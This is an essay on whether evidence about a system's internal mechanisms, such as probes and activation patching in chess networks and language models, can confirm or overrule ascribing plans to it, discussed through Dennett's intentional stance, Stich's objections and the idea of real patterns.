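# Whether evidence about internal mechanisms can confirm or overrule the ascription of plans

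## What does it mean to ascribe a plan, and what counts as evidence about mechanism?

To ascribe a plan to a system is to claim that it is working towards some outcome through a series of steps. People ascribe plans to each other, to animals and to machines, mostly from their behaviour, and often make good predictions by doing so. Philosophers disagree about what makes these ascriptions true. Some hold that a system has a plan if treating it as having one predicts its behaviour well enough. Others hold that something inside the system must represent the later steps and guide the earlier ones. The dispute has become partly empirical, because researchers can now record and alter the internal activity of artificial neural networks that play chess, solve puzzles and write text.

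A chess program is playing Black. Its king is on c8, and White's bishop has just captured a pawn on a7. The program moves a pawn from b7 to b6. This closes the diagonal along which the bishop arrived, though it captures nothing and makes no immediate threat. The king already guards b8, the bishop's only other way out, so unless White gives up the bishop for the pawn on b6, Black can move the king to b7 and then take the bishop. An opponent who thinks "it is planning to trap my bishop" can predict the king move.

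Now suppose a programmer inspects the program's internals. She might find that it worked through the sequence of pawn move, king move and capture, and chose the pawn move because the sequence ends in the capture. Or she might find a learned association between a bishop on a7 and a pawn move to b6, with nothing that represents the capture. The program could make the same moves in both cases. It is not obvious whether the opponent, on hearing the programmer's report, should take anything back.

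### Three stances on a chess program

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) used a chess-playing computer as the main example in his account of such ascriptions. He described three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting its moves.

Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what the machine will do from its actual physical state and the laws of nature. In principle, they could trace the input energy through the circuits until a move appeared. Dennett called that "a pointless and herculean labor" and thought the stance useful mainly for breakdowns, as when we predict that an unplugged computer will not reply. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the physics and predicts from how the program works, assuming that each part does its job. The parts may range from components that generate strategies and test consequences down to single transistors.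 A patient reader of the code could predict the pawn move by following the instructions, without knowing anything about silicon. An opponent who takes the intentional stance also ignores the code and asks which move would be most rational, given the goals and rules of chess and the program's information about the position.

Each change of stance makes prediction easier but adds an assumption. A prediction from the design stance fails if the system malfunctions. A prediction from the intentional stance can fail for that reason or because the design is poor. If a chess program has a blind spot for trapped bishops, for example, an opponent who takes the intentional stance will expect the pawn move and be wrong. Dennett thought the intentional stance was worth this added risk because the best chess computers were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance. He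 treated the choice of stance as pragmatic, so the same person can take the intentional stance to play against the computer, the design stance to redesign it and the physical stance to repair it.

Ten years later, *True Believers* (Dennett 1981) set out the steps of an intentional-stance prediction. The predictor decides to treat the system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, then which desires it ought to have, and finally predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. As a working rule, the predictor credits the system with all the relevant truths that its experience has made available. The chess program is therefore taken to believe the truth about where every piece stands and how each one moves, and to want to win and, as a means, to win material. From these beliefs and desires, the predictor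 infers the pawn move.

The predictor starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational, and assumes less if the system's record requires it. If a program regularly misses three-move combinations, its opponent should not expect the trap. The predictor may also have difficulty because they do not know what information the program has, because the program's goals do not single out one best move, or because they play worse than the program and fail to see the move.

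The programmer who opens up the program is taking the design stance. With a neural network, she has no written instructions for the strategy, because it came from training, so she has to discover the design by experiment. She is looking for a mechanism, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines, following the philosophy of science, as a set of entities and activities organised so as to produce a phenomenon. Evidence about mechanism is evidence about which entities and activities those are.

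### What a plan adds to a prediction

An opponent who says that a chess program plans to trap the bishop is claiming much more than one who predicts a single move, such as pawn to b6.

Part of the extra commitment is that the king will later come to b7 and then take on a7. But a system's later steps can be predictable without the system having a plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Anyone can predict what it will output ten steps from now, but the task requires no planning.

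By ascribing the plan, the opponent also predicts that the program will change its route if the first one is blocked. Suppose White puts the other bishop on e4, where it covers b7 and keeps the king away. If the program plans to win the trapped bishop, it should look for another attacker, such as a knight on b5. That change would refute a prediction of one fixed series of moves, but not the ascription of the plan. Dennett emphasizes this kind of resilience. In a passage quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he writes that the patterns described in terms of belief, desire and intention absorb "physical perturbations and variations".

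According to the ascription, the program pushed its pawn to b6 in order to capture the bishop. An experimenter can test part of this without looking inside the program, by changing the position so that White's a-pawn is on a5. The push then no longer traps the bishop, because White's pawn can capture on b6 and then protect the bishop from the king. If the program still pushes, the claim that it does so to win the bishop looks doubtful. If it doesn't push, its early move depends on the later opportunity to capture, as the ascription requires.

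That dependence has more than one possible explanation. A learned rule such as "push when there is a bishop on a7 and no white pawn on a5" would pass the same test without containing anything about a capture. Testing further positions would eliminate that rule but not more elaborate ones. Much of the disagreement about plans is over what "for the sake of" means. It could require only that the earlier moves vary in the right way with what they make possible, or it could require that the prospect of the capture play a part in the process that produces the pawn move.

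### What a lookahead mechanism is

A process that met the more demanding reading would be a lookahead mechanism, an internal process that represents a later step or outcome and uses it to choose an earlier step. A process that represented a single later capture and used it to choose a pawn move would qualify, even if it didn't compare thousands of lines of play the way conventional chess engines do.

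A plan contrasts naturally with a heuristic that responds only to the current position. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. Because forks are often good moves, a network could learn to play them from their geometry without ever computing what happens next.

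A system can also represent a later step without using it to choose an earlier one. Hanna and Ameisen show the difference with two examples. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a language model must choose between "a" and "an", which depends on the word that follows. If a representation of "accountant" makes the model favour "an", the model is using a later word to choose an earlier one. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the model may represent "Austin" as soon as it has processed "Texas", and that representation may cause it to write "Austin" two words later. But the model would probably have written "is" without that representation, so it wasn't using "Austin" to choose the earlier word.

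In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) turn the same idea into a procedure. They look for an internal feature that points to a word the model has not yet written, suppress it early, and let the model continue. They count the case as planning only if the next word changes, at least one word on the way to the target changes, and the target disappears. If the feature matters only immediately before the target word, they call it improvisation. They also keep a "can't say" class for cases such as targets that already occur in the prompt, where the model may be attending to the earlier word rather than preparing a new one.

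### Probes and activation patching

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity. To look for the bishop plan, researchers would run the network on many positions, record its activity at some layer, and label each record with the best move two turns later. They would then train the classifier to predict the label from the record, and test it on positions that were not in the training data. Jenner and colleagues did something close to this with Leela Chess Zero, a neural chess engine.

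A probe's high accuracy shows that the information can be extracted from the network. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers train the probe separately from the network, so its success leaves open whether the network uses what the probe finds. The probe may even be computing the answer itself. A chess position and the rules determine the best line of play, so a sufficiently powerful classifier could calculate a later move from only a record of where the pieces stand. This is one reason many researchers prefer simple probes and compare their scores with scores on control tasks.

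Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a network can encode information without using it. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from these networks with 78 to 83 per cent accuracy, against 50 per cent for guessing, and about as well as from networks trained on mixed tenses. Some of the information came from pretrained word representations, but even without them the networks encoded some properties they did not need. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in large language models that were asked to count how often a particular letter occurs. Probes could often recover the correct count from a model that then gave a wrong one.

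To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to intervene on its internal activity. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced one method, which removes the information from that activity and measures what happens to the output. Another method, activation patching, replaces part of the activity with activity from a different run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activity, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one chosen part with the saved version. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that part carries information about which landmark the prompt names.

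For the trapped bishop, the two inputs could be the original position and the one with White's pawn on a5. The experimenter runs the network on the original position but replaces the activity at a7 with that from the altered position. A sharp fall in the network's preference for the pawn move would show that the original activity at a7 carried something the network needed for that choice. Copying in the other direction tests whether the activity from the original position is sufficient to restore the pawn move where the network would not otherwise play it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that neither result implies the other.

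They also warn against reading too much into either. A patching result concerns only the difference between the two inputs, and it holds only for the inputs tested. When the experimenter disturbs a component, a backup may take over and make that component look unimportant. An effect on the output also doesn't by itself show what the patched activity represents, since the activity at a7 might encode the bishop's present danger rather than a future capture. Jenner and colleagues tried to reduce this ambiguity by choosing alterations that changed the strong network's preferred move but had little effect on a weaker network, because they reasoned that simple heuristics would miss the difference. A good case for a lookahead mechanism therefore combines evidence about what the activity represents with evidence about how the network uses it. Even then, the mechanism may not determine the move. *The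 Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes positions in which Leela's lookahead operates normally but the network's last layers override the result.

Some evidence about mechanism comes from a system's behaviour. Williams and colleagues point out that patterns of breakdown and odd behaviour in edge cases can reveal which algorithm a system is running. For example, if a program still pushed to b6 in the position with the pawn on a5, that would show it was following a cruder rule.

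### Confirming and overruling

Evidence about mechanism confirms the ascription of a plan when it justifies more confidence in the ascription than the behaviour alone did. It overrules the ascription when it gives sufficient reason to withdraw it, even though the behaviour still fits. Evidence can also lower confidence in an ascription without overruling it.

"Confirm" and "overrule" are ambiguous, because evidence might bear on how well an ascription predicts, whether it is true, or whether it explains. If the programmer finds only the learned association, the opponent can go on predicting ordinary games as before, but now has reason to expect mistakes in positions where the association fires and the trap does not work. Better or worse predictions do not settle whether the ascription is true without some view of what having a plan is. As for explanation, "It pushed the pawn because it was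 going to take the bishop" seems to give a cause, but a person could predict well with that sentence while being wrong about the cause. Dennett separates a strategy's success from the reasons for it, remarking that if astrology did predict some people's behaviour, we would still want to know why it worked.

Whether mechanism bears on the truth of a plan ascription depends on the kind of relevance it has. A banknote, for example, is genuine because the central bank issued it. Its origin is constitutively relevant, meaning that it is part of what being genuine is. The watermark is only evidentially relevant. It is evidence that the note is genuine, but a forgery can have a perfect watermark and a genuine note can have a botched one.

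Dennett draws a similar contrast for belief. On one view, asking whether a person has a certain belief is like asking whether she has caught a certain virus. The answer is an internal fact, which others can guess more or less reliably from outward signs, and examining the brain could in principle "trump" those guesses. On the opposing view, the question is more like asking whether she has style. Dennett thinks neither comparison, stated so baldly, fairly describes any serious theory, and his own theory takes something from both.

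The difference is clearest if we imagine that the opponent already knows what move the chess program would make in every possible position. If mechanism is only evidence about plans, the programmer's report can then neither support nor undermine the ascription, because it was useful only for indicating what the program would do in positions nobody had tried. But if having a plan partly consists in having a lookahead mechanism, her report could still overrule the ascription.

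## Does the intentional stance say anything about inner workings?

Dennett became bolder about what the success of the intentional stance establishes. In 1971, he claimed only that people can explain and predict a chess computer's moves by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, not that it really has them. Someone who dislikes the word "belief" can speak of "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots" and predict the same moves. By 1981, he held that a believer is any system whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously", and that to believe something is to be a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief. If we extend this to plans, the chess program plans to trap the bishop if the interpretation that best predicts its moves includes that plan, whatever mechanism produces those moves.

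To keep the intentional stance from applying to everything, Dennett requires that it add predictive power. He imagines someone who interprets a lectern as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. The lectern stays put, as predicted, but the interpretation adds nothing because we already knew that the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs to fit. In chess, the stance does add predictive power. A player usually has many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen reasonable ones, so an opponent who considers which moves make sense can rule out most of the others.

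A second worry is that the criterion depends on who is predicting. An engineer can predict a thermostat from its wiring, and a clever enough physicist could predict a person from their particles. Dennett replies that we can choose whether to adopt the stance, but that how well it would work is an objective fact. He imagines Martians who calculate every finger movement of a stockbroker placing an order, and argues that they would still miss something if they didn't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order. He later explained such patterns in terms of compression and noise.

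### The queen that comes out early

In *A Cure for the Common Code?*, an essay in his 1978 collection *Brainstorms*, Dennett recalls the designer of a chess program complaining to him that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful, because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But the rival program contained no explicit statement, at any level, that it should get its queen out early. Dennett concluded that the remark described an emergent feature of the computations the engineers had built.

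Cummins quotes this passage in *Inexplicit Information* (1986) and asks what might be happening inside such a program. Perhaps it checks its pieces in ascending order of value and moves the queen only when no lesser piece has an acceptable move. If its test for acceptable moves favours aggressive ones, few opening moves will pass, and the queen will come out early as a side effect. Or perhaps the program has poor tactics for controlling the centre, which good opponents exploit until only a queen move can protect its knights. Cummins remarks that in that case getting the queen out is really the opponent's goal.

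The designer's remark could fit either program, but the two would play differently in some games. Against a weak opponent who didn't exploit its tactics, the program that fights for the centre might not bring its queen out, while the program that rewards aggression probably would, unless a lesser piece had an aggressive move. Someone who knew which mechanism a program used would therefore know when to rely on the remark.

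Cummins thinks that mechanism also bears on whether the remark is true. He argues that even a program with an explicit instruction to deploy the queen early does not believe that it should do so. It merely executes the instruction, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. For the information to count as a belief, the program would have to be able to use it as a premise in reasoning and assess it against evidence. The program's record of where the pieces stand comes much closer to meeting these conditions. In his view, the programmer is the one who believes that the queen should come out early.

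The example concerns a standing preference, but a similar one can be given for plans. Pawns block the queen at the start of the game, so bringing it out takes at least two moves. An opponent might say that the program moved its king's pawn in order to free the queen. If the program chose each move in a separate evaluation, and nothing in the first evaluation represented the second move, the opponent could predict both moves correctly even though the program stored no plan. Ascribing a plan can therefore be useful even when nothing inside the program corresponds to it. Whether the ascription is also true depends on Dennett's further claim that predictive success is enough for truth, which the example does not establish.

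The absence of a stored statement such as "I should get my queen out early", or an equivalent, does not show that a program has no lookahead mechanism. The program could still examine a later position in which its queen is active and choose a pawn move because of it.

### Mary, Ruth and Sally

The same essay contains a parable about a person, Mary, and two robots, Ruth and Sally. Stich (2011) retells it in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, a critique that dates from the early 1980s. Ruth's internal processes model Mary's as closely as you like, although her hardware may be quite different. Sally produces the same outputs as Ruth from the same inputs, but uses a different computational strategy. Dennett grants that Sally may be a poor psychological model of Mary, since Sally's delays and errors may not match Mary's. But he holds that Mary's beliefs and desires predict Sally's actions as well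 as they predict Ruth's. Ned Block, who defends psychologism, also cites the parable.

Suppose Mary, Ruth and Sally all play the pawn move that traps the bishop. Mary and Ruth chose it by thinking ahead to the capture, while Sally arrived at it in some other way. From the intentional stance, there is no difference between them, so if one plans to win the bishop, they all do.

The parable depends on how different Sally's and Mary's errors can be. A slightly longer pause before a move doesn't change what Sally does. But if she overlooks a capture that Mary would have seen, ascribing Mary's plans to her will give the wrong prediction. The ascriptions can be equally predictive only if such differences are too small or too rare to affect actions as we ordinarily describe them.

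### Abstracta and illata

If a plan need not correspond to anything inside the system, it is unclear what kind of thing it is. In *Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology* (1981), Dennett used a distinction between illata and abstracta that, as Stich notes, comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. Illata are theoretical entities that scientists suppose to exist and to have effects. Abstracta are "calculation bound entities or logical constructs".

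A centre of gravity is an abstract object. An engineer can calculate, correctly or incorrectly, that a load has raised a lorry's centre of gravity so far that the lorry will tip over on a bend. But no part of the lorry is its centre of gravity, and the centre of gravity of a ring lies in the empty space in the middle. Taking the lorry apart and finding no centre of gravity among the pieces would not show that it never had one.

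Dennett classed the beliefs and desires of everyday psychology as abstracta, and plans would presumably go with them. Inner representations belong to what he called sub-personal cognitive psychology, which studies a system's functional organisation. If the programmer found a representation of the bishop's capture, it would be an illatum, distinct from the plan itself, just as a lorry's heavy engine is distinct from its centre of gravity. The representation might still explain why ascribing the plan works.

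Dennett supported this classification with a story about a murder. Jacques shoots Pierre in Trafalgar Square, Sherlock arrests him on the spot, Tom reads about it in the *Times* and Boris reads about it in *Pravda*. All four men believe that a Frenchman has committed a murder in Trafalgar Square. But their experiences and interests are so different that they are unlikely to share a single inner state. Stich agrees, but denies that beliefs must therefore be abstracta. In his view, we can say that Jacques and Boris believe the same thing as long as their inner states are similar enough for the purposes of the conversation. By the same reasoning, two chess programs could share a plan although they encode the capture differently, and both encodings could still be causes of the pawn move. Dennett was not consistent on the point, since elsewhere in the same paper he placed the ordinary notion of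 belief somewhere between abstracta and illata.

### The instrumentalist reading and its verdict

On the instrumentalist reading, a plan ascription is a tool for prediction, and all that matters is whether it works. Dennett sometimes encouraged this reading. In *Brainstorms*, he allowed that we could treat the states we ascribe as "idealized fictions" in a calculus for predicting and explaining action. In a 1987 passage that Fodor and Lepore quote in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, he sketched a consensus he saw emerging that strictly speaking there are no beliefs or desires, although talk of them is "practically indispensable". He is less extreme in *True Believers*, where he calls belief a perfectly objective phenomenon.

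One argument for the reading starts from why intentional predictions succeed. Dennett would bet that more than nine hundred of a thousand American mathematicians would answer thirty-five if asked for seven times five. He would make the same bet about any Martians we could talk to. The prediction relies on what a competent system ought to answer and assumes nothing in particular about its design, so he concluded that its success neither confirms nor disconfirms any particular picture of the design. An instrumentalist also accepts the converse, that no picture of the design can confirm or disconfirm the ascription if the predictions stay the same. To get from Dennett's point to the converse, the instrumentalist needs the further premise that someone who ascribes a plan is committed only to the predictions.

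Another argument is that demanding more would let discoveries about the brain overturn ordinary ascriptions of plans. Suppose that planning a picnic meant being in a certain kind of brain state or running a certain program. Neuroscientists might then discover that the people we describe as planning picnics do not all share any such state or program, and we would apparently have to say that they do not share that plan. Dennett thought two people were no more likely to run the same program than to have brains with identical chemical descriptions. Stich explains that a large part of the appeal of Dennett's position was that it protects our conception of ourselves as responsible agents from discoveries in psychology and neuroscience.

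If the instrumentalist reading is correct, evidence about mechanism matters only if it changes predictions. Suppose the programmer finds only the learned association between a bishop on a7 and the pawn move. In the mirror image of that position, the bishop has captured on h7, Black's king is on f8 and the trapping move is pawn to g6. A program that looked ahead to the capture should find this move too, but the association does not cover it, so the opponent has a reason not to expect the trap on that side. But if the programmer found a collection of associations that covered every position in which a bishop could be trapped, the opponent's predictions would stay the same, and an instrumentalist would see no reason to withdraw the ascription.

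This verdict follows from a broader commitment of interpretationism. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) write that the conditions for belief and desire must be ones "an interpreter could notice without knowing the internal cognitive structure of the believer". They apply this to language agents, programs that give a language model a memory and a routine for making plans. One such agent, which Park and colleagues placed in a simulated town in 2023, had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident and asked them which activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this long series of conversations would be very hard to explain without mentioning the party.

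The agent also wrote its plans in English and stored them in its memory, where anyone with access could read them. The program with the wandering queen stored no such plans. For an interpretationist, though, ascribing a plan to either is correct if it makes good enough sense of the behaviour. Another agent that gave the same invitations, and would have adapted in the same ways, would count equally as planning a party even if it stored no plan.

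Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a "supplemented" version of interpretationism, on which being interpretable as having a belief is sufficient for having it only if certain background conditions also hold. As an example, they cite Dennett's requirement that the ascription explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. Someone could add a lookahead mechanism to these conditions. The mechanism would then be part of what it is to have a plan, but an interpreter could no longer tell from behaviour alone whether all the conditions were met.

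Dennett was suspicious of architectural requirements that make no difference to performance. In *Get Real* (1994), he discusses Ivan Fox's distinction between minds that perceive through representations and minds that perceive through what Fox calls surrogates. Fox allows that the two might behave identically. Dennett asks what practical importance the difference would then have, and how anyone else could establish it. He was then working with the engineers of Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT. He says they would care about a missing feature if Cog would blunder about or get lost in endless computation without it. By that standard, a lookahead mechanism would be worth insisting on if a program without one played worse or took too long to move.

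### Stich's objections

Stich's main objections are to Dennett's assumption of rationality and to his instrumentalism. An ideally rational system believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicts itself, but we often need to describe people who fall short of this. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives the wrong change, we suppose that he is bad at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or is trying to cheat. An astronaut may set his controls wrongly because he forgot to allow for an asteroid that he could see through the window. A chess player may likewise plan to trap a bishop and forget that a knight can rescue it. A perfectly rational player who knew where the knight stood would not have had that plan, so a predictor who assumes perfect rationality cannot ascribe it.

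Stich finds two responses in Dennett's work and calls them the hard line and the soft line. The hard line is that serious irrationality has no coherent intentional description, so we must use the design stance instead. Dennett sometimes adds that natural selection keeps such irrationality rare. Stich answers that selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that once fell ill after a meal may do well to treat all similar foods as poisonous, even if most of them are harmless.

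On the soft line, predictors can ascribe beliefs to systems with imperfect memory or reasoning, and discover those limits by observation. Stich thinks this line is much better. Dennett had reservations, and compared a permitted level of error in belief to a chess rule that allows a certain number of illegal moves. He later accepted that we use what we have learned about human error to correct our predictions, but insisted that these corrections rest on a framework of rational norms. In *True Believers*, he also gives a more radical response, arguing that in cases such as self-deception there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs a person has.

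On the soft line, the programmer has more to contribute. An opponent deciding how far to lower the assumption of rationality can study the program's past mistakes, but may learn its limits sooner from its internals. If the programmer discovers that the program never considers positions more than two moves ahead, the opponent has good reason to doubt ascriptions of longer plans. An instrumentalist can accept this, because the limit affects what the program is likely to do.

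Stich's objection to instrumentalism is harder to accommodate. He doubts that we can think of each other as responsible agents while treating beliefs and desires as mere conveniences for calculation. Stich admits that this is largely a hunch, but he finds support in a concession in Dennett's 1980 reply to him. Dennett said that, on his account, our status as believers would survive almost any discovery about the brain. He allowed some exceptions from science fiction, such as the discovery that certain "people" are organic puppets remotely controlled by Martians. But the puppets behave as they did before anyone discovered the transceivers in their heads, and the intentional stance predicts their behavior just as well. Stich concludes that if we would stop regarding them as believers, our concept of belief is not an instrumentalist one.

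A defender of Dennett could reply that the predictions do change, because a puppet will collapse if someone jams the signal, and that we were predicting a larger system all along, one that includes the Martian. The same would be true of a chess machine with a human player hidden in its cabinet. An opponent who says "it is planning to trap my bishop" has detected a real plan but credited it to the machine instead of the player. This reply is reasonable, but a defender who makes it concedes that a discovery about the inside can overrule an ascription to a particular system. The concession does not imply that planning requires lookahead. The puppet is disqualified because its control comes from outside, which leaves open how a system that controls itself must choose its moves.

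Stich holds that beliefs are functional states that can cause behaviour, and that we identify them by their similarity to our own. He accepts that, on this view, there are no beliefs or desires if the brain turns out to lack the kind of organisation that everyday psychology assumes.

### Where Dennett expects to find machinery

Dennett's criterion for belief is behavioural, but he thought the success of the intentional stance needed an explanation from inside the system. In 1971, he compared intentional descriptions to loans. A theorist who calls an event in the brain a message or a command assumes that something else in the brain can understand it, and so borrows some of the intelligence the theory was supposed to explain. The theorist repays the loan by finding mechanisms that do the same job without anything having to understand a message. "It is planning to trap the bishop" may predict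 a chess program's moves very well, but a theorist who relies on it takes for granted the competence that a psychologist or an engineer would want to explain.

*True Believers* goes further, arguing that Dennett's apparently shallow criterion severely constrains what a genuine believer can be like inside. Dennett begins with a thermostat, to which we might jokingly ascribe half a dozen beliefs. Connected to different equipment, it could regulate the water in a tank, so its states have very little to do with heat in particular. Suppose that engineers give it an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the job of buying its own fuel. Its internal structure will have to become far more complicated, and it will be much harder to use for anything other than heating a room. At some point we can say that it contains a representation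 of its surroundings, though Dennett thinks there is no precise moment when this becomes true.

This is compatible with Dennett's earlier claim that successful predictions do not confirm any particular design. Such predictions can make very simple designs implausible, but they leave many complex ones open. Dennett also says that we first discover that the intentional strategy works on a system, and then try to interpret some of its internal states as representations. In his view, a state is a representation because of its role in regulating the behaviour of such a system. On that account, the programmer could not identify a representation of the capture without knowing what it contributes to the program's play.

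Dennett separates two empirical claims. The first is that the intentional stance captures a real pattern in behaviour, and he considers this confirmed beyond scepticism. The second is that a pattern in the brain has roughly the same structure and produces the pattern in behaviour. According to the language of thought hypothesis, the best-known version of the second claim, each belief we can usefully ascribe corresponds to an inner state made of parts, much as a sentence is made of words.

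Dennett argues for the second pattern on the grounds that a system without it would become too complex. As a system has to deal with more inputs and possible actions, the internal complexity it needs tends to grow by orders of magnitude. A chess program could store the right answer for a few positions with trapped bishops, but not for every position that might arise in ordinary play. The brain is finite and fast, yet it somehow copes with a much larger problem. Dennett infers that it must use some compact and extendable system of representation, and human language is the only model we have of one. He expected some version of this hypothesis to prove correct, but he denied that it was inevitable and noted that every model proposed so far had run into the same growth in complexity.

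Applied to chess, this reasoning makes a compact internal method more likely than a vast table of answers. It does not show that the method is lookahead, since a small set of rules of thumb might also be compact. Researchers who looked inside the program for a counterpart to its plan would be testing whether the second pattern exists. If they found that it chose its moves in some other way, Dennett would have to revise his expectations about the machinery, but by his criterion the program would still be planning to trap the bishop, as long as that plan remained part of the most predictive interpretation of its play.

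## What makes a pattern of planned behaviour real?

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) went beyond the instrumentalist reading and defended what he called mild realism. On this view, an ascription can describe a real pattern in a system's behaviour, even if nobody has noticed it.

Dennett's comparison of beliefs to centres of gravity had not settled whether beliefs are real, because one critic thought centres of gravity were obviously useful fictions and another thought they were obviously real. Dennett replied that the interesting question about an abstract object is whether it is any good. He gave the example of his lost sock centre, the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost. It is as precise as a centre of gravity, but he doubted that it had any scientific value. To explain why beliefs and plans are better abstract objects, he began with a much simpler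 kind of pattern.

### Bars in the noise

Dennett printed six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. One program produced them all by printing ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, which makes five black bars. It also added random noise, which affected 1 per cent of the dots in the cleanest picture, a quarter in two others, and half in the noisiest, where nobody can see any bars.

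One way to transmit one of these pictures is to list whether each of its 900 dots is black or white. Dennett calls this list the bit map. It takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A much shorter message can describe the cleanest picture as alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, except for dots 57, 88 and a few more. Dennett borrows the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition, on which a series is random if no description of it is shorter than the full list. He concludes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

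Describing the dots as bars with exceptions can save bits even when there is a lot of noise. Picking out one dot from 900 takes about ten bits, so a plain list of 225 exceptions would be longer than the bit map. But an efficient code can record which quarter of the dots are exceptions in about 730 bits. It needs 900 bits only when half the dots are exceptions, and then mentioning the bars saves nothing.

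The sender can't cheat by calling the pictures A to F and transmitting a single letter. Dennett points out that the naming system would have to cover every possible picture of 900 dots, and some of its names would then be as long as the bit map. For the same reason, an interpreter can't explain a system's behaviour by coining a word for whatever it happened to do.

### What an ascription saves

Suppose a warehouse robot moves one step at a time, north, south, east or west. Listing its route takes 2 bits a step, or 200 bits for 100 steps. An observer says the robot plans to carry each parcel to the loading door by the shortest route, and this description predicts 90 per cent of its steps.

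The observer can now transmit the route by stating the plan and correcting its mistakes. Saying whether the prediction was right costs less than one bit a step, because it usually was:

0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits.

On the one step in ten where the prediction was wrong, the observer must also say which of the other three directions the robot took. That takes log₂3, or about 1.58 bits, and adds 0.16 bits to the average. The total is about 0.63 bits a step, so 100 steps take 63 bits and the ascription saves about 137. If stating the plan takes 40 bits, the net saving is about 97 bits. The ascription saves the 40 bits needed to state the plan after about 30 steps.

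More detailed ascriptions take more bits to state. The extra detail in "It is taking the parcels to the door because a lorry is waiting" is justified only if it improves the predictions, perhaps because the robot stops when the lorry leaves. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, finds a similar rule of parsimony in Dennett's work, that we should not ascribe more specific contents than prediction requires.

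Dennett notes that we sometimes want every detail of a pattern, sometimes want to know only how much noise there is, and sometimes ignore the noise. People who ascribe plans mostly estimate the noise or ignore it. They say where the robot is going and expect it to go wrong now and then, without listing the exceptions.

### A chess player made of dots

Dennett uses the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, to extend his argument from dots to minds. The game takes place on a grid of cells, each either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off or stays off. The whole grid is visible, and anyone who applies this rule can predict it perfectly.

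Some groups of cells behave like objects. A glider, made of five cells, travels diagonally across the grid, and another group, called an eater, can destroy it in four ticks. In principle, one could build a universal computer from such parts and have it play chess against itself. On one estimate, a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about ten trillion cells, which would require a screen three kilometres wide at a millimetre per cell.

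An observer who recognises the chess player can predict the next stream of gliders by working out White's best move, instead of calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. This prediction can fail, because the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine. But as with the Martians and the stockbroker, the pattern exists even for someone who could calculate every cell.

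With the bars, the observer saved bits in a message, but in this example the observer mostly saves calculation, because the rule and the starting grid already determine everything that follows.

The observer also needs a key matching glider streams to chess moves. If the key had to change after every move, the observer would be inventing the game. According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary of *Really Real Patterns* (2021), Millhouse holds that a pattern is less likely to be real the more complex the interpretation it requires.

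Dennett argues that such patterns have causal power. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its message will affect the crowd more than changing the colour of its letters. He concludes that the sign has its effect through the beliefs it produces, and that we discover a causal power whenever we find a predictive pattern of this kind. By this standard, "it pushed the pawn to win the bishop" can be a causal explanation even if nobody has identified an inner state that represents the capture.

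### When pattern and machinery come apart

As Dennett describes the view of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, beliefs are real only if the pattern we dimly see in behaviour also exists, more cleanly, as a pattern of structures in the brain. Behaviour would then resemble the six pictures, which were printed by a program that generated perfectly regular bars and then added noise.

Dennett answered with another set of pictures, which began as black dots clustered loosely around five positions, with no sharp edges. He then repeatedly placed a tiny window at random on each picture and turned every dot inside it to the majority colour. Bars gradually appeared, although the process contained no instruction to draw them. A careful viewer can still tell the two sets apart, because the edges in the second set are more often slightly out of place. Dennett thinks it can be rational to ignore that difference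 and describe both sets as bars.

Two warehouse robots could head for the same door using different mechanisms. One computes the shortest route but has a loose wheel. The other has hundreds of local habits, shaped by training, that together usually take it to the door. On the real-patterns reading, the same plan can be truly ascribed to both. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), which defends applying the real-patterns idea to language models, takes this view of belief. It argues that probably nothing in the head consistently corresponds to a belief, since we believe things we have never thought about, such as that the moon is not made of cheese.

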